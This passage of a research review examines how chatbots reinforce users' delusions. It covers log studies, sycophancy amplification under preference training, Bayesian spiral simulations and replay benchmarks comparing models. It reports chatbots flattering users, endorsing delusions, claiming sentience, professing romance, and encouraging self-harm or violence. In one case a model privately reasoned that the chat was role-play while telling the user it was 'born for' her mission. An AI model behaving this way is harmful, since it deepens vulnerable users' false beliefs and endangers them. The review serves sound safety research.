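Moore and colleagues also asked which codes predict that a conversation will go on for longer. For each code, they fitted this regression to the messages that could carry it:

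log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the code is present, 0 if not) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation already past) + error

The key number is β₁. After a coded message, e^β₁ times as many messages remain as after an uncoded one at the same relative point, so a β₁ of 0.69 means about twice as many remain.

A romantic message from either the user or the chatbot predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. When the chatbot claimed sentience, the rest was more than 50% longer. Moore simplified this for Futurism, saying that conversations were about twice as long after either kind of message.

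The regression in effect measures which behaviours are more common in long conversations, and can't show whether a message made the conversation longer. It compares messages at the same fraction of the way through, so the number remaining depends entirely on the conversation's total length. At the halfway point, seven messages remain in a 14-message conversation and 700 in a 1,400-message one. A code that is more common in long conversations will therefore have a positive β₁, even if the user would have written just as many messages without it.

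Those behaviours could be common there for several reasons. A chatbot's declaration of love might persuade someone to keep talking. Someone who has already stayed for 500 messages might also have grown attached to the chatbot and drawn such declarations from it. Or both might result from a third factor, such as a manic episode, in which a person may write all night and fall in love quickly. The regression doesn't compare conversations by the same participant with one another, so it can't control for such differences between people. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that these topics could promote heavy use or result from it, and call for long-term studies that could identify causes without harming participants.

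They nevertheless recommend that general-purpose chatbots not claim sentience or express romantic or platonic interest in users. They base this mainly on their reading of the logs, in which a belief that the chatbot was sentient often came before other delusions. Such caution is reasonable because a chatbot can be useful without expressing love for users, but it rests on a judgement about the transcripts, and the regression adds little support.

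### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Two of the researchers read every message the annotator had flagged in the most serious categories. They confirmed 69 of the 81 user messages flagged for suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm, and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts about others. They then looked at the three messages after each one. The percentages below can overlap, because a chatbot could acknowledge someone's feelings and also discourage the act.

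After the 69 suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's pain in 66.2% of cases. It discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and it encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After the 82 violent messages, it validated the user's feelings in 59.6% of cases and discouraged violence in only 16.7%.

The March version gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence, 33.3% and 17%. The summary of the published version gives 33.3%. The 17% may be a mistake, since it matches the rounded figure for how often the chatbot discouraged violence.

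In one case, a user threatened to kill people at an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested he first try to bring her back, and told him he could take revenge afterwards if he still wanted to.

Even the published figure for violence is uncertain. The researchers confirmed the users' messages by hand, but they relied on the annotator to code the chatbot's replies. In the validation sample, a majority of the human raters confirmed only three of the ten messages the annotator had flagged as facilitating violence, and three of the ten it had flagged as discouraging it. The annotator may do better on replies to an openly violent message, where the subject is clear, but the true rate of encouragement could still be well below a third. The figure for discouraging self-harm is more reliable, since the raters confirmed seven of the ten flags.

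These messages also come from very few people. Only three participants sent five or more suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more violent ones. Moore told Futurism that such exchanges were "edge cases" among the participants, though "obviously concerning". The results show that chatbots sometimes failed badly in a crisis, but they can't be used to estimate how often chatbots fail across all users in crisis.

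### Who is missing from the study

The participants came forward because they believed a chatbot had harmed them, so the sample leaves out people who spiralled and never recognised it, as well as people who stopped early and thought little of it. The interviews by Yang and colleagues offer only limited independent support, since many of the same people supplied logs to this study.

Most of the evidence concerns GPT-4o, which accounted for 81% of the chats where the logs recorded the model. GPT-5 accounted for 11.8%. For nearly half of the participants, the team couldn't tell which model had replied. GPT-5 also produced sycophantic and delusional messages, but there were too few to compare the two models fairly. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4o, so the study's percentages may describe current chatbots poorly. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) presents an evaluation of delusion-linked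 behaviour in chatbots.

The study has no comparison group of equally heavy users who came to no harm, so it isn't clear which behaviours are unusual. A chatbot may also affirm a contented novelist or a student revising for an exam in 65% of its messages. Moore and colleagues say that their codes describe what happened to these 19 participants and can't distinguish delusional logs from ordinary ones. An engineer who turned the codes into a monitor would still need to test it on ordinary conversations to find out how often it raised false alarms.

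## How user and chatbot strengthen a false belief together

Most explanations of delusional spirals describe a feedback loop. Each reply makes the user a little surer, and the user's next message gives the model more to agree with. In the surveyor's case, one turn of the loop might run like this:

1. He writes that his rivers could be a kind of script.
2. The model restates the idea in his own vocabulary and enlarges it by proposing an alphabet.
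3. He treats the reply as a second opinion, and his confidence rises.
4. His next message takes the alphabet for granted and asks what the rivers spell.

The model then writes its next reply from a conversation in which the alphabet is already accepted as true. *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (Dupré, 2026) describes three features that psychiatrists think combine to make such replies persuasive: chatbots mirror the user's writing style, tailor content to the user, and avoid contradiction. The surveyor would find it easier to doubt a generic answer about rivers written in an unfamiliar style.

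Small increases in confidence add up quickly. Under Bayes's rule, the odds on a belief after new evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. Suppose the surveyor starts out 10% confident, or at odds of 1 to 9, and treats each encouraging reply as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The first reply raises his confidence only to 14%, but the sixth takes it past 50%. Ten replies multiply his odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which gives odds of 6.4 to 1 and a confidence of about 86%.

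He multiplied correctly but used the wrong likelihood ratio. If the chatbot would have praised the idea whether or not it was true, the ratio is 1 and his estimate should still be 10%. Even if the first reply contained real information, nine more that repeat it add nothing, and his estimate should have stopped at 14%.

### Why models agree

Developers train chatbots partly on human preferences. People compare two replies to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the developers adjust the chatbot to write replies that this "reward model" scores highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this process increases agreement with false claims. In the idealised version of the training, the new probability of a reply y to a prompt x is

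π_new(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) × e^(β·r(x, y))

where π_base is the model before this training, r is the reward and β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards.

For example, suppose a model agrees with a false claim 40% of the time and corrects it 60% of the time, and agreeing replies score one point higher. With β = 1, the weight on agreement becomes 0.4 × 2.72 = 1.09, against 0.6 for correction, so the trained model agrees 64% of the time. With β = 2, it agrees 83% of the time. A model that initially agreed only 1% of the time would agree just 3% of the time after training with β = 1. This kind of training amplifies a tendency the model already has, and only if that tendency earns a higher reward.

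It is less clear how much people's preferences favour agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public datasets of human preferences. In one, the preferred reply was the more agreeable of the pair 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. The gaps were often largest where the user was right. Raters therefore don't seem to prefer flattery in general, but a model could still learn to agree from cases where the user is right, and then agree with false claims too.

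Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect from information given to models after training. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. The profiles described invented people, but the set-up resembles a chatbot that remembers its user.

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, is the best-known case of preference training going wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

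Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its automated tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the model. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process and released the update anyway. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Because a thumbs-up rates a single reply, such ratings could reward every step of a spiral that builds up over hundreds of replies.

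OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. It had changed several things at once, so the effect of the ratings can't be isolated. The update also lasted less than a week, so it can't explain the conversations in the Jacquez and Soelberg lawsuits, which allegedly went on for months. Other versions of GPT-4o must also have been agreeable enough to cause concern.

### Why a perfectly rational user can still spiral

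*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether only careless reasoners fall into these spirals. The model simulates both the chatbot and the user, who follows Bayes's rule without error.

The simulated user wants to know which of two statements is true, such as "vaccines are safe" and "vaccines are dangerous". The first is true in this example. Each round has four steps:

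1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing towards the falsehood.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π it is sycophantic and picks whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
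4. The user updates her belief on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The user began each conversation 50% confident of the falsehood. The researchers counted a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if her confidence reached 99%.

Each report multiplies her odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, the same ratio as in the surveyor's example. To reach 99%, she must hear twelve more reports for the falsehood than for the truth, since 1.5¹² is about 130 and 1.5¹¹ is about 86. An impartial chatbot gives, on average, three reports for the truth for every two for the falsehood. The chance that reports for the falsehood ever lead by twelve is then (2/3)¹², or under 1%, by the standard formula for a random walk. The simulated rate was also very low. It rose with π and was significantly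 above this baseline even at π = 0.1. At π = 1 it reached one half, because the replies then carried no information and her belief grew from whichever opinion she voiced early on.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of what the user had said. It caused some catastrophic spirals, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every value of π above zero. Random errors push a user in both directions and partly cancel out, whereas sycophantic errors push her further in the direction she already leans, which makes her more likely to voice the same opinion next time.

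They then tried two remedies. The first was to forbid the chatbot from inventing anything. Spirals became less common but still increased with π, because a chatbot can mislead by choosing which true facts to report. When the user voices the false opinion, the chance that at least one of the two facts supports it is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. A truthful but fully sycophantic chatbot reports a supporting fact whenever it has one, so the user hears accurate evidence for the falsehood 64% of the time, compared with 40% from an impartial chatbot.

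The other remedy was to warn the user. The warned user knows the chatbot's strategy but not how often it is sycophantic (π), so she estimates this as she goes along. Her rate of catastrophic spirals was much lower, but it stayed above the baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5. The rate declined from 0.6 upwards, because such constant agreement makes the sycophancy easier to detect. A moderately sycophantic chatbot is therefore more dangerous to a warned user than a highly sycophantic one. Combining the remedies didn't eliminate spirals either. Against a warned user, a sycophantic chatbot restricted to true statements was more effective than one that invented facts, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

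Chandra and colleagues point out that two real users, Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres, also kept spiralling after they began to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy. Torres, an accountant, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe.

Real people could resist a sycophantic chatbot better than the simulated ideal user that Chandra and colleagues call an upper bound. A real person can end the conversation or consult another source, such as a geologist, and the simulated user can do neither. The simulated user also begins undecided, while most people would start out very doubtful that rivers carry messages, and in the simulations a stronger initial belief in the truth made spirals rarer. The result does show that a spiral doesn't require bad reasoning, but it can't be used to estimate how many people will have one. It applies best to someone who has stopped listening to anyone but the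 chatbot.

### What real logs show about influence in each direction

Mehta and colleagues looked for the loop in real conversations, using the logs of the same 19 people whom Moore and colleagues studied. A language model had labelled each of 390,447 messages as endorsing a delusion or not. The researchers then estimated how earlier endorsements by each speaker changed the odds of another one:

log-odds(next message endorses a delusion) = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

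Here α sets the speaker's baseline, z₁ tracks the other speaker's past endorsements, and z₂ tracks the speaker's own. Each z jumps with a new endorsement and then fades at a steady rate with every turn. The β values, which can differ from person to person, convert z₁ and z₂ into changes in the log-odds.

To test for a loop, Mehta and colleagues refitted the model without the chatbot's influence on the user. The fit became far worse (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 on 3 degrees of freedom, where about 8 would be significant at the 5% level). The chatbot's earlier messages therefore help predict whether the user's next message will be delusional, even after the model accounts for the user's own earlier messages.

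The table gives estimates for all four routes of influence. The half-life is the number of turns the affected speaker takes before the influence falls by half. The last column gives the average influence present across the logs, which depends on both how often endorsements occurred and how strong they were.

| Route | Strength (log-odds) | Half-life (turns) | Average influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
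| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message has a very strong effect on the chatbot, but about a fifth of that effect remains one turn later and a twentieth after two. The chatbot's effect on the user is weaker but lasts longer. The chatbot's effect on itself is by far the largest on average. In about a quarter of the chatbot's messages, its own earlier endorsements had raised the odds of another endorsement more than sevenfold. The user's own earlier messages had that large an effect on the user in under 3% of messages. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel because the user can start a delusion with one message, and the chatbot then sustains it by staying consistent with its own replies.

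This differs from Chandra and colleagues' simulation, where the chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion and would drop a false belief as soon as the user did. If the estimates are right, reducing sycophancy won't be enough, and developers should also test whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a delusion, as Mehta and colleagues recommend.

The estimates show only that each speaker's messages predict the other's. A worsening manic episode could produce the same pattern by affecting both speakers' messages. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that hidden causes like this could make the method's results misleading.

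The labeling process may also create some of the pattern. The annotator saw the three preceding messages when it judged each one, so a delusional message could make the next few look delusional too. That would inflate the apparent influence between nearby messages, where most of these effects occur. The model also includes endorsements but not corrections, so it can't show whether a chatbot that pushed back would have slowed the spiral.

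### What happened with simulated users

Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) used simulated users in *AI Psychosis* because trying to draw real people into delusions would be unethical. They selected 1,166 Reddit users who had posted at least 100 times in forums on topics such as paranoia, hearing voices and depersonalisation (a feeling of being detached from oneself). The comparison group posted about subjects like cooking and engineering and never in mental health forums. To simulate each person, the researchers gave a small language model five of that person's posts and told it to reply in the same style. Each simulated user then talked for 34 turns with GPT-5 or one of two small open models, Llama-8B and Qwen-8B.

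The researchers measured the conversations with DelusionScore, a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be delusion-related, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose by about 0.02 per turn with all three chatbots among simulated users based on the mental health forums, and fell by about 0.01 in the comparison group. It rose fastest in talk that questioned whether reality is real, where the chatbots often replied with statements like "it can be difficult to fully prove what is real".

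The paper's introduction reports an average increase of 233% over the comparison group. That figure is hard to reconcile with the detailed results, where the average score was 0.72 to 0.75 in one group, roughly double the 0.37 or 0.38 in the other. A percentage is also a poor way to compare a rising trend with a falling one, so the slopes are more useful.

Even the slopes don't show that the chatbots caused the rise, because the two groups started from very different posts, and a language model told to imitate someone preoccupied with unreality may elaborate on that theme whatever the chatbot writes. The study's last experiment gives better evidence that the replies affected where the simulated conversations went. It kept the same kind of simulated user and changed the replies. At each turn, the researchers calculated the score of the user's latest message and included it in the chatbot's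 prompt. The chatbots became more cautious and stopped building on the user's premises, and scores fell by nearly 0.02 per turn instead of rising. Two people who labelled 100 of the conversations by hand mostly saw the same difference.

It is doubtful how far this carries over to real people. A simulated user has no real conviction that could weaken, and Shimgekar and colleagues describe the conversations as stress tests. The score also partly measures subject matter, because the classifier was trained on posts sorted by forum. Someone describing depersonalisation could score highly, although it isn't a delusion. A chatbot could also lower the score merely by changing the subject, while a real user who dropped the topic might still hold the belief as firmly as before.

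### Could mania explain most cases?

The online essay *A Simple Model of AI “Psychosis”* suggests that most so-called AI psychosis is really mania or its milder form, hypomania, which would mean that these studies concentrate on the wrong thing. Mania is a period of abnormally high mood and energy, often with racing thoughts, grandiose ideas and little need for sleep, and at its most severe it can bring on delusions. In the essay's account, flattery inflates self-esteem, an always-available chatbot keeps people talking through the night, and lost sleep causes much of the harm. The essay predicts the worst outcomes among people who were already prone to mania. It also argues that the chatbot doesn't steer anyone towards psychosis but continues the conversation in the user's frame, so its replies follow the user's mood.

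Østergaard (2025), in *Chatbots and delusions*, independently made a similar suggestion, that chatbots may drive mania by reinforcing elated mood, keeping pace with racing thoughts, fuelling hypersexuality and depriving people of sleep. When he tested this by posing as a hypomanic user, ChatGPT matched his enthusiasm, including for his astrology-based cryptocurrency. He concedes that this was one conversation, staged to prove a point. The essay likewise says it doesn't try to establish that its account is true. One reader objected that the diagnostic sign of mania is needing less sleep, whereas most people who stay up until 4 a.m. with a chatbot are tired the next day.

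Psychiatric illness, lost sleep or drug use preceded many of the documented episodes, which is good evidence that many of these users were already at risk. The grandiose theories in the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied are also what one would expect from people with mania.

The claim that mania in particular explains most cases has much less support. Researchers at Aarhus University found mainly worsened delusions in the Danish hospital records. Chat logs can't supply a diagnosis, and Mehta and colleagues' model counts turns rather than hours, so it can't distinguish a sleepless night of chatting from a week of short chats with the same number of turns. Comparing the times of messages with the growth of the belief could at least show whether signs of mania came first. If mania usually comes first, the earliest warning signs may be night-long sessions and a quickening pace of messages,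 before the user has written anything false.

Prior risk and the feedback loop are also compatible explanations, since risk helps explain who spirals, and the loop helps explain what they come to believe and why the belief lasts. Drug use, for example, doesn't explain why the British patient cited ChatGPT's advice when he refused his medication. That case is hard to explain if the chatbot only reflects the user's state. So is the finding from the logs that the chatbot's earlier messages improved predictions of the user's later ones, although a shared hidden cause could also produce that pattern.

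The evidence mostly favours the essay on whether chatbots steer users towards psychosis. GPT-4o gave the British patient some sensible advice, which would be unexpected from a system with that aim. A spiral can also develop without such an aim. The chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' simulation favours neither truth nor falsehood, yet it leads some users to near-certainty in a false belief by agreeing with whatever they said last.

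## How a long conversation changes the model's replies

A chat log contains only the replies the user received. Researchers can use replay to test what a different model would have written to the same person, or what the same model would have written after seeing less of the conversation. They give a model a recorded conversation up to some point and judge its next reply.

### Replaying real spirals

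For DelusionEval, an evaluation released in August 2026, Moore and colleagues replayed excerpts from the real chat logs they had already coded. They cut the logs into histories of up to 20 messages and picked those that clearly showed one of 16 chatbot behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. This gave them 589 different histories from 18 users, and they used some for more than one behaviour.

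Suppose one window contains ten of the surveyor's messages and the ten replies he received. The researchers first give the model under test only his opening message, and it writes a reply. They then give it his opening message, the original chatbot's reply and his second message, and it replies again. After ten rounds it has written ten new replies. The researchers score each one but never add it to the conversation, so the next round always continues from the original log.

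Another language model, GPT-5.1, marks the behaviour as present or absent in each fresh reply, by the same method that the team used to code the logs. The tested model's score for behaviour a is

S_a = (Σ_h Σ_u s_a,h,u) / (Σ_h U_h)

where h is a history, u is a user turn in it, s is 1 if the fresh reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and U_h is the number of user turns in the history. In words, the score is the share of all fresh replies, pooled over the histories chosen for that behaviour, in which the behaviour appears. If it appears in 3 of 10 replies in one history and 6 of 8 in another, the score is 9/18, or 50%.

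The method tests every model on the same words from real people in trouble, which a simulated user may not reproduce. But the user's messages stay the same whatever the tested model replies. If the model told the surveyor in the first round that four maps prove nothing, his second message would still read as a reply to the original chatbot's praise. Replay can therefore show whether a model joins a spiral already under way, but not whether it would have started the spiral or whether a cautious reply would have ended it.

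### What 350 earlier messages did

Moore and colleagues tested the effect of length by adding up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before each window and rerunning GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026. In the windows chosen for discouraging self-harm, all of which involved a user with suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage it rose from 30.0% with no added messages to 41.1% with 350. With more added messages, GPT-5.4 also gave delusional replies more often and discouraged violence less often.

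The 30.0% is harder to interpret than the rise because the score covers every user turn in a window, including any that didn't call for a warning. Some of the "failures" may therefore be reasonable replies.

The rise may partly reflect which windows each test included. The baseline used all the windows, but the 350-message test used only those with at least 350 messages before them. Those windows come from deep inside long conversations and might be harder for a model however many earlier messages it sees. Moore and colleagues also plotted results for a constant set of windows, but only for delusional replies and for discouraging violence. The self-harm windows come from only six people.

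Length could also matter for a simple reason. A longer history contains more of the original chatbot's bad replies, and the tested model might copy them. To separate the two effects, the researchers fitted this equation:

y = α + β_d × (N / 100) + β_p × (p / 0.1) + error

Here y is 1 if the fresh reply shows the behaviour, N is the number of added messages, and p is the share of the chatbot's earlier messages that showed it. β_d is the change in the probability that y is 1 for every 100 added messages when p stays the same.

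For every additional 100 messages in a conversation, replies expressing romance, friendship or a unique bond became about 6 percentage points more common, and delusional replies about 4 points more common. Replies discouraging harm became about 4 points less common. The researchers found no clear effect of conversation length on sycophancy or on replies that facilitated harm.

Copying one behaviour therefore explains at most part of the effect. Other behaviours in the history might also contribute, because p counts only the one being scored. For example, earlier romantic messages might prompt the model to claim sentience. The user's own messages also accumulate and could affect the replies. All the added text came from conversations that had gone wrong, so the experiment can't show whether 350 messages about a harmless subject, such as gardening, would have had the same effect.

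In the logs, romantic messages and claims of sentience were more common in long conversations. Moore and colleagues suggested that safeguards on these subjects might weaken over many turns, but the logs alone did not settle whether they do. The replay supports their suggestion for one model. GPT-5.4 wrote more affectionate replies when it had more history, even though the user's latest message was the same at every length.

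### How far models differ

Moore and colleagues tested 16 models available by spring 2026. The table gives scores for some of them and, for comparison, for the original chatbots' replies in the same windows.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims sentience | Metaphysical themes | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 41.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 51.8% | 47.4% |
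| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 68.5% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 80.6% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 56.3% | 85.7% | 25.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 85.3% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 20.8% | 5.7% |
| Original replies | 85.4% | 81.1% | 92.6% | 28.0% |

The overall score for "delusional" replies combines the first three columns with a fourth behaviour, false claims about the chatbot's abilities. GPT-5.4 scored 15.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 64.1% and Grok 4.20 about 70%. This score understates the gap between models because most of GPT-5.4's 15.6% comes from metaphysical themes, which needn't involve a false belief. On endorsement alone, a stricter measure, GPT-5.4 scored 1.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.8%.

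A model with a low delusion score can still be unsafe. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, rarely endorsed delusions, but it discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of replies, the lowest rate of any model tested.

Newer and larger models weren't consistently better. GPT-4o had a higher delusional score than the older GPT-4 Turbo (50.3% against 32.3%), and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote affectionate replies about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason before replying made no statistically clear difference.

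An example from a larger Qwen model suggests one way that extra reasoning can fail. A user wanted to travel the world telling people how her AI had come to life. In its written reasoning, the model classed the conversation as creative role-play and noted that it shouldn't claim real sentience. It then told her, "this is the mission I was born for". She may well not have known that the model was treating the conversation as role-play.

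With only 18 users, one unusual person could distort the ranking. Moore and colleagues repeated the comparisons they highlight 18 times, leaving out a different person each time, and none of the comparisons reversed. An independent check would still be useful, because they used an OpenAI model as the judge, and OpenAI and Google helped fund the work.

### Why GPT-4o did better the second time

GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies whose source is known, but it scored much lower when the researchers reran it on the same conversations. The delusional score fell from 86.2% in the original logs to 50.3%, and the sycophancy score fell from 62.2% to 35.5%.

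Moore and colleagues expected a drop because they had selected the windows for containing harmful replies. If you roll a hundred dice and then reroll only the sixes, about a sixth of those will show a six the second time, although nothing about the dice has changed. A chatbot's replies also vary by chance, so if it replies again at the points where it did worst, the new replies will usually look better.

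The replay also left out OpenAI's hidden instructions, memory of other conversations, and possibly later updates to the model, any of which may have made the original replies worse. It used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, while many of the best-known spirals took place in 2025, after OpenAI had updated the model. Some of the original replies may also have come from other models, since GPT-4o accounts for 64% of them and the source of another 26% is unknown.

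All the tested models had lower delusional scores than the original logs, but this is weak evidence of progress because GPT-4o itself also scored lower when it was rerun. The rerun is a fairer baseline, and GPT-5.4 is still a large improvement on it, at 15.6% compared with 50.3%. Because the original instructions and memory were missing, all of these scores may be lower than those of chatbots in everyday use.

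### When a longer history makes a model safer

A longer conversation can also give a model more evidence that the user is ill. To test this, Nicholls and colleagues had a researcher play "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe, over 116 turns with an early version of GPT-5, that reality is a computer simulation. They then sent 12 test messages to five models with none of this history, with the first 50 turns, and with all 116. They sent four other messages only with the full history. Human raters scored the replies for risk and for safety, each from 0 to 3.

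GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast was already at 1.65 with no history, so it had less room to get worse.

The other two models' safety scores were higher after 50 turns, rising from 1.71 to 2.71 for GPT-5.2 Instant and from 1.96 to 2.79 for Claude Opus 4.5. The replies to one test message, in which Lee asked for experiments to test the simulation, suggest that the earlier messages made his request recognisable as a symptom. Without any history, the request could be read as a philosophical question, and GPT-5.2 offered him some tests of perception that might prove him wrong. After 50 turns, it refused and told him that his interpretations were becoming "fixed, explanatory, and self-reinforcing".

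Gemini 3 Pro used the same evidence differently. When Lee proposed stopping his psychiatric medication, Gemini with no conversation history warned him that seeing hidden patterns can be an early sign of a crisis. After 50 turns, it still gave the sound advice to keep taking the drug, but it confirmed his delusion by arguing that the drug protected his ability to catalogue "glitches" in the simulation. If Lee later decided that the medication was hiding the glitches, this argument would no longer give him a reason to take it.

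Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes made the same mistake after the full history. In one reply it argued against recruiting followers while assuring Lee, "The ledger is real. Our resonance is real." Its safety score at 116 turns was 2.47, a little below its peak at 50 turns. Real spirals can run to thousands of messages, and this experiment doesn't show whether the improvement would last that long.

The evidence is also limited in some ways. It comes from one invented conversation history and, with few exceptions, one reply to each test message. The raters didn't know which model had written a reply, but they did know how much of the history the model had been given.

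These results seem to conflict with the replay of real logs, in which replies from GPT-5.4, a later model in the same line as GPT-5.2, got worse as conversations grew longer. The different starting points may explain this. Lee's test messages began with no context, and most of GPT-5.2's improvement came in the first 50 turns. Most of GPT-5.4's replies already followed part of a harmful window before the researchers added anything. The first few dozen messages may contain most of the evidence of illness, while hundreds more mainly add text whose pattern the model continues. This explanation is untested, and the two experiments also used different models, users and measures.

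### How soon models recognised an illness

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) tracked how models' replies changed from day to day. They wrote 30 messages from a simulated user in the prodrome of psychosis, the period of early symptoms before a full episode. He starts with work stress and a question about online privacy. By day 10 he suspects that someone is targeting people like him to alter their thoughts. They sent one message a day to each of 15 models and kept the script the same whatever the models replied.

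Four psychology students rated the replies. The main measure was the first day a model used clinical framing, the researchers' term for describing what was happening as a possible mental health problem. The researchers sorted most of the models into four groups.

| Pattern over 30 days | Models | First clinical framing |
|---|---|---|
| Very early, with advice to stop using the chatbot | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 |
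| Recognised the problem but never advised a break from the chatbot | GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | Days 7 and 14 |
| Late, and often unstable | Claude Opus 3, 4 and 4.1, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Days 21 to 26 |
| Never | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4 | None |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 identified the problem in their replies on days 5 and 6 and continued to do so for most of the month, so they fit none of these groups.

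A model can recognise that a user is ill without protecting him. Both GPT-5.1 models eventually described the user's state as a clinical problem every day, but they still replied like a supportive companion. Neither ever suggested that he take a break from the chatbot, even though the chatbot had become part of his delusion.

Sterna and colleagues regard Claude Haiku 4.5's reaction on day 3 as premature, because a worried person may first need reassurance and help in testing the belief. That day the user writes that he slept badly and kept thinking about being watched through his devices, which is worrying but not rare. All 15 models received the same script about a man who was becoming ill, so we can't tell from the study how often Haiku would react the same way to a healthy person with a privacy worry. We would need to know that to judge whether its early response is a strength.

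It is also unclear whether the late group responded to the build-up or to a single message. Claude Opus 4.1 changed abruptly on day 21, and GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3.5 followed on day 22. The close timing suggests that something explicit the user wrote around then triggered the change, rather than three weeks of smaller signs.

### Separating the delusion from the length

In both of these experiments the user became more unwell as the conversation grew longer, so neither can separate the effect of length from the effect of the user's condition. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) kept the length fixed and varied whether the user had a delusion. They based 30 simulated users on 40 reported cases in which a chatbot had reinforced a delusion, and had a language model play each user for 16 turns. Each user had two versions, which began with the same untroubled opening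 and became distressed on the same schedule, ending with thoughts of harming themselves or others. Only one version held a delusion, for example that the AI was sentient or that the user had a divine mission.

The researchers tested six models under minimal instructions. With the delusional users, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of turns. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models did so in 53% to 61%. All six stayed below 6% with the other users, which is unsurprising because those users had no delusion to confirm.

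The replies to distress are a better comparison because both versions of each user needed help. The models detected distress about equally often in both versions, but when a delusion was present, they directed the user to professional or other support up to 4.5 times less often. Both versions had the same number of turns, so length can't explain the difference.

Accumulation still mattered in another way, because models failed more often the further they had already accepted the user's premises. Failures weren't linked to how warmly a model had responded to the user's feelings, so a sympathetic reply is not itself the problem. If the surveyor were in despair because nobody could read his rivers, a chatbot could acknowledge the despair without agreeing that there was anything in the rivers to read.

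Aquilina and colleagues also tried having the model assess the user before each reply. Assessing distress alone didn't reduce confirmation of the delusion, and its safety benefit disappeared when a delusion was present. Assessing whether the user was delusional and adding advice on how to respond did reduce it. But the models that most needed this help were unreliable at detecting the delusion.

Two raters with clinical training agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.57) with the intended labels for whether a simulated user's message contained delusional content. Some of the "delusional" messages may have been milder than intended.

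### The same model in a different product

Most of these experiments used an API, which lets software send text directly to a model. Ordinary users type into a website or app, where the company may add hidden instructions and filters. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared API and website access to GPT-4o and GPT-5. The language model Kimi K2 played the user in 56 conversations of 20 turns, on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, delusions of grandeur and invented science. For the website conversations, research assistants copied every message across by hand.

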